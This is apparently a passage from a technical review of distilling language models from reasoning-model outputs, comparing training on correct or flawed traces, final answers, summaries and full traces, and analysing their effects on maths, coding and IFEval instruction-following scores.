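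In the paper's main experiment, the teacher had its reasoning mode switched off and wrote visible step-by-step solutions of about 1,337 tokens, although the paper presents this as a study of training on long reasoning. A smaller comparison using reasoning traces gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with incorrect ones.

Two details make the result less strange. The students were mostly base models, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer a question properly, which wrong answers can also teach. Many of the wrong answers were also nearly right, so a student could still learn from their reasoning. In one example, the task is to multiply a long row of fractions in which almost everything cancels. The teacher finds the pattern and cancels correctly, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

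Correctness mattered somewhat more in an earlier experiment, whose student model was already instruction-tuned. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. The average over four maths benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 66.3% with correct traces and to 63.1% with incorrect ones. (The paper's table gives the starting average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.) The paper treats the 3.2-point difference as minor. It is about a quarter of the gain from correct traces, but most of it comes from three problems on the 2024 AIME.

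Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, made a comparison closer to replacing community answers. They trained small students on human-written solutions, or on step-by-step solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a non-reasoning Google model. They split the model's solutions by whether the final result was correct. These are the scores for one student, Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Human solutions | Model's wrong solutions | Model's correct solutions |
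| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

The human solutions were correct, so correctness can't explain why training on the model's wrong solutions worked better. But when the same model wrote both sets, training on the correct ones usually helped more. The difference was largest on Countdown, which involves combining three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target number. One wrong operation makes the answer wrong, and the solution contains little else to learn from.

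Training solutions can also be too flawed to help. When Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, the student's MATH-500 score fell to 8%. But a solution marked wrong may contain only a single arithmetic slip. The researchers read ten of the teacher's ordinary wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct results, four were fundamentally flawed. A filter that checks only the final result will therefore discard some good reasoning and keep some bad reasoning.

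Such filters can also change which problems the student sees. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. Filtering removed many long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A comparison like this changes correctness, difficulty, length and the amount of data all at once.

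### Correct answers can still be bad training data

Two other 2026 papers held correctness fixed and varied how the teacher reasoned. Both studied trace training, so they show which features of a training response can matter, but not how much those features matter when the student sees only final answers.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same 935 maths problems. For one set, the model saw only the problem. For the other, it also saw the correct answer and was told to reason towards it. The researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the copy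 trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On GSM8K, the scores were 95.4% and 90.5%.

The traces written towards a known answer often stated it near the start and then justified it. The student learned to do the same, but at test time it didn't know the answer. It wrote longer traces than the student trained on normal traces and got more problems wrong. Telling the teacher to derive the answer before stating it cut the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3. The damaging traces were also shorter, but that didn't cause the loss. When Lee and colleagues cut the normal traces to the same length, the student still scored 95.0%.

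The choice between two good teachers can also matter. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces for about 500,000 maths problems from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Students trained on the gpt-oss traces scored between 4.8 and 21.0 points higher on average than those trained on the R1 traces, depending on the student. The researchers attribute this to R1's tendency to jump between ideas without following them up. A third of R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss.

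They tested this by removing the 20% of R1's traces with the highest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". This raised the average score of one student, Qwen3-8B, by 2.0 points. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered it by 2.9 points. These results support their explanation and show that length alone is a poor guide to a trace's quality.

### Extra steps and the habit of checking

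More text doesn't help if the steps don't follow from one another. Li, Cao and colleagues replaced every step in their training traces with steps from unrelated problems. The student still wrote long responses full of phrases like "wait" and "alternatively", but its average fell to 44.5%, from 54.2% before training. When they shuffled the steps within each trace instead, it scored 56.1%. When they replaced 70% of the digits with random ones, it still reached 62.0%. The student seems to have learned more about how one step leads to the next than about arithmetic.

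In the same experiment, the researchers approximated answer-only training by deleting all the reasoning steps and keeping the final worked solutions, which were all correct. The student's average dropped to 49.5%, so training on correct, well-explained answers from a reasoning model doesn't guarantee a gain. Before this training, the student was already instruction-tuned and wrote out its steps, so it had less to learn from worked solutions than a base model would.

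Learning to check answers is a less likely cause of the rise than it may seem. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching a candidate answer in their traces. More than 90% of the time, further reflection left the answer unchanged. The researchers then made six versions of the training traces, cut after the first to the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Students trained on the versions with the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and only 0.3 from correcting it later.

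Even trace training, which shows the student a lot of checking, produced very little successful self-correction. An answer-only student sees far less checking, so self-correction probably explains little of the gain on GSM8K or HumanEval.

### What was wrong with the old answers?

In maths, the community answers may explain much of the gap. Some of Wang and colleagues' prompts came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems with short written solutions. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on NuminaMath's solutions, its MATH-500 score dropped from 84.8% to 70.4%, and its average response shrank from 684 tokens to 515. In the direct experiment, the student trained on community answers also scored below the base model on GSM8K.

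The short solutions skip steps, but unfamiliar wording is a problem too. Yu and colleagues trained students on NuminaMath solutions with the standard loss, which adds −log p for a token of probability p, and with an alternative that adds −p. The two gradients (the directions and sizes of the resulting parameter changes) are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

With the standard loss, a token with probability 0.01 gets 100 times the weight it gets with the alternative, while a token with probability 0.9 gets only 1.1 times. The standard loss therefore pushes the student much harder to copy wording it would rarely choose. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 22.8% on the five maths benchmarks with the standard loss and 37.4% with the alternative. The training solutions were identical, so their correctness can't explain the difference. But the student's responses also grew from 633 to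 906 tokens, so extra computation may have contributed.

Rewording the solutions can help without changing the loss. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH-500 rose from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached after training on the teacher's own correct solutions. But familiar wording isn't always better. In the comparison by Li, Xi and colleagues, R1's traces were much easier for students to predict than those from gpt-oss, yet students learned less from them.

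GSM8K scores most likely rise because R1's answers are more fully worked and closer to how the student already writes, with correctness playing a smaller part. The coding gain is harder to explain. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, given DeepSeek's result on V2.5, and the MBPP scores suggest that students learn a little more from correct code than from incorrect code. Wording may also matter. Paraphrasing the human-written MBPP solutions raised one student's score, that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 28% to 46%, compared with 47% for the teacher's correct solutions. The other two students gained only 5 and 6 points, which could be luck on a test of 200 problems.

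## What does the student miss when the reasoning is left out?

Even a correct, fully worked answer can leave out reasoning that R1 needed to produce it. R1 wrote the answer with its reasoning trace in context, while a student trained only on the answers has to produce it from the question alone.

Call the question Q, the trace T and the final answer A. The teacher first samples a trace, with probability p(T | Q), and then an answer, with probability p(A | Q, T). Once a developer deletes the traces, only pairs of Q and A remain, and the student's loss is lowest when its predictions match

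$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, T)$$

Without the reasoning, the ideal student learns the probability that the teacher gives each answer, averaged over all the traces the teacher might have written, weighted by how likely each trace is. If 70% of the traces for a problem lead to 12 and 30% lead to 24, the ideal student gives 12 a probability of 0.7.

A student that matched p(A | Q) perfectly would be right as often as the teacher, so the averaging isn't harmful in itself. If the student always chose the most probable result, it would beat the teacher on this problem, assuming that 12 is correct. The difficulty is in computing the average, which the teacher never has to do because it works through one trace and then answers. The student has to reach the same result without that work, and how hard this is depends on how much of the work A repeats.

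### Two kinds of answer

An example in Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, has an answer that repeats all of it. The problem gives two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), and asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The final answer, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, goes through these steps:

1. ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2), and a − 3b = (10, −4).
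2. Parallel vectors have proportional components, so (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4).
3. Multiplying out gives −4k + 12 = 20k + 20, so k = −1/3.

Each line of the answer follows from the question and the lines above it by a small calculation, so the student loses very little by not seeing the reasoning trace. For example, when the student has to predict −1/3, it already has −4k + 12 = 20k + 20 in its context.

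For example, a reasoning model asked to write 8,051 as a product of two primes might try 7, 11, 13 and so on, fail with every prime up to 79, and find that 83 works. Its final answer could then be: "8,051 = 83 × 97. Both factors are prime." This is correct and easy to check, but the student has to predict 83 straight after the equals sign. The smaller factor must be below 90, and 2, 3 and 5 are easy to rule out, which leaves 21 primes. If the student can't tell them apart and they are equally common in the training data, the best it can do is give each a probability of about 5%. Its loss on that token would then be 3.0, while a model that had just read the trace would have a loss close to zero.

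Training will raise the probability of 83 for this question, and after three passes through the data the student may have memorised it. Memorising 83 doesn't help with 8,633, which is 89 × 97. The student can carry over the form of the answer to the new question, so it may well give a plausible but wrong prime as confidently as the teacher gave the right one.

The student could avoid guessing by trying the primes one by one in its visible answer. But R1's final answers leave out the search, so imitating them makes the student less likely to write it out. This could be why the instruction-tuned student in the previous section got worse at maths after Li, Cao and colleagues trained it on correct final solutions with the reasoning steps deleted.

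### How much can a model work out before it writes?

A language model does some computation before each token, so it doesn't always have to guess when an answer skips steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on that computation. These models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another, however long the question is. To do more, the model has to write a token and read it back in on the next pass. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of such steps can reach. It proves that if you replace a model's working with text that doesn't depend on that working, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, regardless of its training.

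One of their tests amounts to tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Small transformers that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased this working, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Transformers trained without written working succeeded only on short series, though those with more layers handled longer ones. The researchers also erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

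Answer-only training may still work despite this limit. A 75-token answer gives the model 75 passes, so an answer like the one about the vectors works through the problem in steps. The limit applies when an answer jumps straight to a result, as with 83. It also concerns how tasks behave as their inputs grow, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular student can solve a particular exam question without writing out the steps. The MATH-500 and AIME losses come from models that had learned to rely on a trace, and a model trained to do without one might lose less.

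In 2024, researchers tried to train models to answer without writing out their reasoning. They called this System 2 distillation, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. A model first answered each question several times using a slow method, such as reasoning step by step or rewriting the question. The researchers kept the answers on which most attempts agreed, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give those answers directly. This worked for joining the last letters of a list of words, ignoring a misleading hint in a question, and judging which of two chat responses was better. It failed on GSM8K, where the model had to give the final answer without any working.

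The limit on depth is one possible explanation. A model can look up the last letters of several words in parallel, but solving a word problem often requires the result of one calculation to start the next. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only slightly more than half of the GSM8K results used for training were correct.

Later models still do badly when they have to answer maths problems immediately. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested ten open models this way, which scored between 11.5% and 46.7% on GSM8K. Llama 3.3 scored 34.3%. The student trained on R1's answers scored 92.2%, so it must have been writing out its steps.

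Sin and colleagues then told the models to state the answer before justifying it. The justification comes too late to help with the calculation, but the instruction still raised Llama 3.3's score from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K, and from 6.7% to 9.9% on a set of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Fine-tuning on the justifications alone usually helped a little more. These gains are much smaller than those from writing out the steps before the answer.

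Bare results can look like good training data when the test questions resemble the training questions. In *MathShikkha*, Ali and Hossain (2026) trained four small models on 1,030 maths problems in Bangla. They trained one version of each model on only the result and another on a worked solution by GPT-5.4 followed by the result. On held-out problems from the same collection, three of the four models did about equally well with either kind of training, while the weakest scored 18.6 points higher with worked solutions. On a separate benchmark, all four models scored 20 to 28 points higher with worked solutions, and three of the models trained on bare results scored lower than before training. R1's final answers usually contain more than a result, so training on those answers alone should do less damage than this.

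### What the GPQA-Diamond scores mean

In the direct experiment, the student scored 40.3% on GPQA-Diamond after training on R1's answers alone and 47.7% when each answer was preceded by a summary of R1's reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summary helps by restoring part of the reasoning process. This is plausible for hard science questions, where R1 might spend most of its trace eliminating options and then give a short argument for the one left. A student that copies only this argument in effect has to pick an option before it writes anything, while writing a summary first lets it compare the alternatives.

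But a summary can have the same problem as the answer, because its writer has also seen the trace. A faithful summary of the search for the factors of 8,051 might be "I tried the primes in turn and found that 83 divides it", and a student can predict the 83 in that sentence no better than the 83 in the answer. Summaries help when they break a large jump into steps the student can manage.

The student trained on V3's answers scored 47.9% without any summary. V3 doesn't write a trace, so it produced each token from the question and the answer so far, which the student also sees. V3 is larger and may still compute things between tokens that the student can't, but it has no hidden written working for the student to reconstruct. A developer can therefore avoid the missing-trace problem without summarising anything, by choosing a teacher that puts all its written working in its answers.

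Missing steps may not have caused the gap at all. The 7.4-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors if each question counts as a single attempt, and at most about 2.3 once we account for each score averaging eight attempts. The base model had already scored 48.0% on GPQA in Alibaba's test. Short written steps also seem to matter much less on this benchmark than in maths. Llama 3.3 scored 49.9% when Sin and colleagues made it answer GPQA questions directly, and 50% on the Diamond questions in Vals AI's test, where it could presumably write out steps before choosing. If writing a few steps makes so little difference, the summaries may have helped in some other way, perhaps by teaching the student to format its choice more reliably. Wang and colleagues would need to compare the students' responses to find out.

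Long traces are more clearly useful on these questions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on R1's full traces and answers for 114,000 questions, and it scored 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond. A later version, trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, reached 53.7%. The student trained on R1's answers alone scored 40.3%, despite having more than four times as many parameters. The two groups used different prompts and test set-ups, so the exact gaps mean little, but the smaller model's lead is striking. It did, however, write a long trace for every question.

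Wang and colleagues also suggest asking the reasoning model to include the essential steps in its final answer, but they didn't have time to test this. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) tried something similar in *Stepwise-Querying*. They asked a teacher for a brief solution, then asked it about each step separately, telling it to derive the step again from the problem and correct any mistakes. They trained the student on the expanded steps in order, followed by the answer. This beat training on an answer with an explanation in all 16 combinations of two teachers, two students and four maths and coding benchmarks. It also beat asking the teacher to explain every step in one go, so the amount of detail in the visible solution seems to matter. However, the extra queries gave the teacher more chances to fix its errors, which could account for some of the gain.

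### Answers, summaries and traces from the same teacher

The direct experiment had no student trained on full traces, so it can't show how much of their benefit a summary recovers. Zhang and colleagues, who mainly studied how to reconstruct hidden traces, included such a student among their baselines. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions, using the answers alone, a summary plus the answer, or the real trace plus the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues also used, wrote the summaries. JEEBench, one of the three tests, consists of physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All scores are percentages.

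| Student and benchmark | Before training | Answer only | Summary plus answer | Trace plus answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 9.8 |

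Students trained on summaries scored higher than students trained on answers alone in all six rows, but only by 1.6 points on average. Training on traces gave an average advantage of 10.6 points over answers alone, so summaries recovered about 15% of the benefit. None of the six gains from summaries is large enough to be convincing by itself. On MATH-500, for example, the standard error of the difference between the two Qwen students is about 3 points. Llama got worse at LiveCodeBench with all three kinds of training, including traces.

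Answer-only training lowered Qwen's score on all three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues think Alibaba had already optimised this model for MATH-500, so its score would have had further to fall. Llama started much lower on that benchmark and gained 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues' student was a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions, so their results and Zhang and colleagues' results on the effect of R1's answers can both be correct.

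Summaries from a commercial model did far worse. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Qwen scored 68.4% on MATH-500 after training on answers alone and 19.8% after training on summaries plus answers. On JEEBench, its score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. These drops look more like a failure to present answers in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. But the summaries may not have been much use anyway. The one printed for the vector problem lists intentions (compute this, then that, then solve) without any calculations.

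### One teacher with its reasoning on and off

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of the value of traces. The researchers used Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, as the teacher. It responded to every prompt both ways, producing 1.6 million pairs of responses, about 1.3 million to general prompts and 300,000 to mathematical ones. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers trained one student on the direct responses and another on the traces followed by the answers, and tuned the learning rate in both cases.

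The evaluation used 12 benchmarks, three each for general multiple-choice, general open-ended, maths multiple-choice and maths open-ended questions. After training on the general prompts, 3-billion-parameter students that had learned from traces matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter students that had learned from direct responses on every group except general multiple choice. There, traces gave small and inconsistent gains, and for students under 1.5 billion parameters direct responses were about as good. Many of those questions test whether a model knows a fact, and a model that doesn't know it usually can't work it out by writing for longer.

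Boizard and colleagues estimate that switching students from direct responses to traces multiplied the computation per question by about 7 on open-ended tasks and by 10 to 15 on general multiple choice. Computation also grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a 3-billion-parameter student that uses seven times its usual computation uses about as much as a 21-billion-parameter student answering directly. Yet it performs only about as well as a direct student with 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the paper's finding that a direct model of some size was always among the most efficient choices. Traces became more competitive in larger students because the direct students' scores levelled off sooner.

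Boizard and colleagues took the direct responses from the teacher's non-reasoning mode, so these correspond to the V3 answers in the direct experiment, not to the R1 answers. The study therefore doesn't test what a student loses when a developer removes the traces. The two modes can produce quite different final text. One prompt pairs a paragraph about a Canadian lottery launched in 1982 with the question of whether it was popular in the 1970s. With reasoning off, the teacher answers no in two sentences, citing the date. With reasoning on, the final answer makes the same point but also covers earlier lotteries and what the paragraph leaves out. For a limit problem in calculus, though, both modes show steps that lead to e⁻³³.

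Testing answer-only training would require a third student, trained on the reasoning-mode answers with their traces deleted. If this student did better than the one trained on direct responses, reasoning would have improved the visible answers enough to make up for the missing trace. Boizard and colleagues have released both sets of responses, so another group could train this student without generating new data.

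## Why does instruction following fall in some cases and rise in others?

In the direct experiment, the student scored 76.9% on IFEval when trained on R1's answers alone, but 61.2% when a summary of R1's reasoning came before each answer. Missing reasoning can't explain the drop, because the summaries restored some of it. The student trained on community answers scored 73.4%, so R1's answers could raise or lower instruction following depending on whether a summary came before them. Much of this difference is due to how IFEval scores a response.

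### How IFEval marks a response

Zhou and colleagues at Google built IFEval to score instruction following without people or a judge model. They listed 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word-count range, a required opening or ending, no commas, or output only in JSON (a strict format for passing data between programs). They added one to three of these to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

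The programs check only the form of a response. For example, one prompt asks for a riddle about Camilla without commas, and its program would accept the single word "hello" but reject a good riddle that contains one comma.

IFEval's prompt-level scores count a prompt as passed only if the model follows every instruction in it, while its instruction-level scores measure the share of individual instructions followed. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes 90% of prompts with one instruction but only 73% of those with three.

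Each score also has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the response as the model wrote it. The loose version also checks seven edited copies, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and accepts the response if the original or any copy passes. This allows for a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:". In 2023, one set of GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% on the prompt-level strict version and 85.4% on the instruction-level loose version. Wang and colleagues report the prompt-level strict score, the strictest of the four.

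### What a summary does to a good answer

Suppose the teacher's answer A follows its instructions perfectly, and a developer puts a 30-word summary S in front of it. These four requests come from IFEval:

| Request | Instruction | A alone | S, then A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe what psychologists do | Use 100 to 120 words | Passes with 110 words | Fails with 140 words |
| List facts about Lionel Messi | Put the entire output in JSON | Passes | Fails, because S is prose |
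| Name the actor who played Gandalf | Repeat the question first | Passes | Fails, because S comes first |
| Write an article about disability | End with "Is there anything else I can help with?" | Passes | Passes |

Responses fail eight of the 25 instruction types almost regardless of what the summary contains. These types are JSON only, repeating the request first, all capitals, all lower case, quotation marks around the whole response, no commas, a response entirely in another language, and a set number of paragraphs separated by blank lines. For other types, the result depends on what the summary says. For example, one prompt asks for a riddle about a key that doesn't use the word "key", and a summary of the reasoning behind that riddle would almost certainly use it. A few types get easier, since a summary helps a response reach a minimum length.

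This is enough to explain the size of the drop that Wang and colleagues found. The summary student passed 331 of the 541 prompts, about a fifth fewer than the 416 passed by the student trained on answers alone. If every prompt had one instruction and all 25 types were equally common, a student that always opened with an ordinary English summary would lose about a third of its passes. This estimate is rough, because some types are more common than others and many prompts have several instructions. But the smaller actual loss suggests that the student sometimes left the summary out or wrote one that followed the instructions.

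The summaries may also have hurt instruction following during training. When a prompt asks for JSON only, R1's answer may be pure JSON, but adding the summary turns the training response into a few lines of prose followed by JSON. The student then learns to break an instruction that the teacher followed. If it learns more generally that such instructions are optional, it could also do worse on instructions that a summary doesn't affect, such as ending with a given phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest that the changed answer format interfered with strict instruction following, which fits either account.

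Reporting the loose score would partly separate the two explanations. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a short introduction followed by valid JSON, which fails under the strict rules and passes under the loose ones. If the student's summaries were usually one line long, removing the first line would let it pass most of the prompts it had stopped passing after training, unless it had also become worse at following instructions. Answers with longer summaries would fail under both sets of rules, so testing them would require deleting the summaries and running the checks again.

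Answer-only training avoids the problem because R1 does its planning in the trace. One training example in *DeepSeek-R1* is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". R1 uses the trace to work out the theme, the rhyme scheme and how to build up to the last line. The answer contains two stanzas, ends with the required phrase, and has no introduction. With the trace deleted, the student is trained on only the request and a response that fulfils it.

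### Maths data can lower the score by itself

A developer can also lower instruction following without changing the teacher or the format of the answers. When Ettinger and colleagues were choosing the SFT data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning models, they tested possible ingredients on the previous generation, OLMo 2. They started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added one kind of data at a time. These are some of the results, all in percentages:

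| Data added to the base mix | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.7 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| Maths | 54.0 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Code | 57.3 | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 |
| Science | 57.3 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 20.7 |
| Safety | 56.0 | 28.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| User conversations | 59.7 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
| Instruction following | 74.1 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

Maths data raised both maths scores but lowered IFEval by 7.7 points, while instruction-following data raised IFEval by 12.4. The teacher was the same in both cases, yet the result closely resembles the trade-off that people attribute to reasoning teachers. IFEval probably fell because maths examples rarely contain instructions about the form of the answer. They repeatedly call for the same kind of worked solution, however the request is worded.

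If IFEval's 541 prompts are treated as independent, the gain from instruction-following data is about 4.4 standard errors, the loss from maths data is 2.6, and the loss from code is 1.5, so the code result could be luck. All seven of the other additions the researchers tried, including two not shown here, lowered the score. This is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because every comparison uses the same run on the base mix. If that run happened to score a little too high, all seven additions would look harmful.

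In the table, each kind of training data also had side effects that couldn't be predicted from its subject, so the results aren't a simple trade of instruction following for maths. Instruction-following data raised GSM8K by 12.1 points, more than maths data did, and lowered HumanEval by 8.6 points.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares ways of selecting a smaller, better subset of a training set. Models trained on the selected subsets scored higher on knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset consistently scored higher on IFEval. The paper concludes that instruction following depends more on covering enough kinds of request than on the quality of each response.

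All four students in the direct experiment trained on the same prompts, so the subject mix can't explain the 61.2%. Those prompts covered much more than maths and code, which may help explain why the student trained on R1's answers alone did not get worse. A developer who collects R1's answers only for maths and code will probably get a lower IFEval score, even if every answer follows its prompt exactly.

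### How well does the teacher follow instructions?

A student can't learn to follow instructions from a teacher whose answers don't follow them, but R1 scored nearly as well on instruction following as the first DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure and V3 scored 86.1%. The gap is 15 prompts, or about 1.3 standard errors. In the direct experiment, the students trained on answers from R1 and from a later version of V3 were even closer, at 0.3 points apart.

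Both teachers follow instructions much better than many older models. DeepSeek reports that its non-reasoning models scored 57.7% with the May 2024 version of V2 and 86.1% with V3 that December. If older models wrote many of the community answers, their weaker instruction following could explain the small rise when R1's answers replaced theirs, though the rise could also be chance.

R1's development shows how little reasoning and instruction following have to do with each other. R1-Zero, despite its high maths scores, reached only 46.6% on IFEval. R1's own scores changed as follows:

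| Version of R1 | Main training just completed | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general data | 83.3 |

RL on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left IFEval almost unchanged. IFEval rose later, when DeepSeek added general data, and the company credits the instruction-following examples in those final stages. How well a reasoning model follows instructions therefore depends heavily on the rest of its training, and two reasoning teachers that are equally good at math could differ a lot in this skill.

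#### Does reasoning make a model less obedient?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that asking a model to reason step by step usually made it follow instructions less well. Of 14 models, 13 scored lower on IFEval. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models trained to reason lost much less, with R1 at 83.3% against 85.2% for V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90.2% with reasoning and 90.6% without. (They used the instruction-level loose score, so the match with DeepSeek's 83.3% for R1 is a coincidence.)

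The researchers then read the responses to all 541 prompts to see where reasoning had made a difference. It helped with producing valid JSON, putting quotation marks around a response, and meeting unusual requirements such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and overlooked a simple limit, such as a maximum word count. Models also broke instructions by adding unrequested help, such as an English translation in a response that was meant to be only in another language.

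Researchers measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and found that models attended less to the words of the instructions when they reasoned before answering. They think this may explain part of the loss in instruction following. If so, a student trained only on answers has one advantage over its teacher, because no long reasoning trace separates the request from its response. The student can still copy the unwanted translations and explanations in the teacher's answers.

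Training on reasoning traces is a larger risk to instruction following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction following on maths problems and found that models trained on long reasoning traces, or by reinforcement learning on reasoning, often followed instructions less well, especially when their outputs grew longer. The paper also found that simple interventions restored some of this ability but made the models reason less well.

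More recent results don't support a general rule that reasoning models are disobedient. Ettinger and colleagues tested several pairs of models on IFEval and on IFBench, a harder benchmark that they did not use while developing Olmo 3. These are the scores for three pairs with 32 billion parameters:

| Model family | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | IFBench, direct | IFBench, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
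| Qwen3 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 88.1 | 85.5 | 37.2 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 88.8 | 93.8 | 39.7 | 68.1 |

On IFEval, the two Qwen families do slightly worse with reasoning and Olmo does better. On IFBench, all three score higher with reasoning, by 6 to 28 points. Only the Qwen3 scores come from one model with its reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs also differ in training, and Olmo's reasoning model had a long period of RL that included checkable instructions.

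Reasoning also seems compatible with following instructions about code. In *SWE-IF* (2025), the May 2025 version of R1 scored 2 to 6 points higher than the March version of V3 in all ten settings of one test. Wang and colleagues used an older R1, but they generated their control answers with the same version of V3.

Among other open reasoning models, *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) reports prompt-level strict scores on IFEval of 81.3% for QwQ-32B and 87.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Harder tests still show clear differences between models. *IFHierBench* (2026) requires a response to satisfy every instruction in a nested set. GPT-5.5 scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.8%, both with high reasoning effort, while R1 scored 15.5%. R1 often followed many of the individual instructions but rarely all of them. If a student were trained on R1's answers to such requests, few of those answers would therefore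 be fully correct unless a developer filtered out the failures.

Models are much worse at following instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in, than instructions about their answers. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that open reasoning models follow such instructions in fewer than 25% of traces on one benchmark. This matters for training on reasoning traces but not for training on answers alone.

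### What happened to Llama-Nemotron?

NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models are easy to mistake for evidence that a reasoning model's answers damage instruction following. A line in the system prompt switches their reasoning on or off. The smallest, LN-Nano, has 8 billion parameters. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives these scores with reasoning off, alongside those of Meta's instruction-tuned model of the same size:

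| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LN-Nano after SFT | Finished LN-Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 81.8 | 69.9 | 82.1 |
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 25.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |

The IFEval scores are at the instruction level under the strict rules, so they aren't comparable with those from the direct experiment. After SFT, LN-Nano scored 11.9 points lower than Meta's model.

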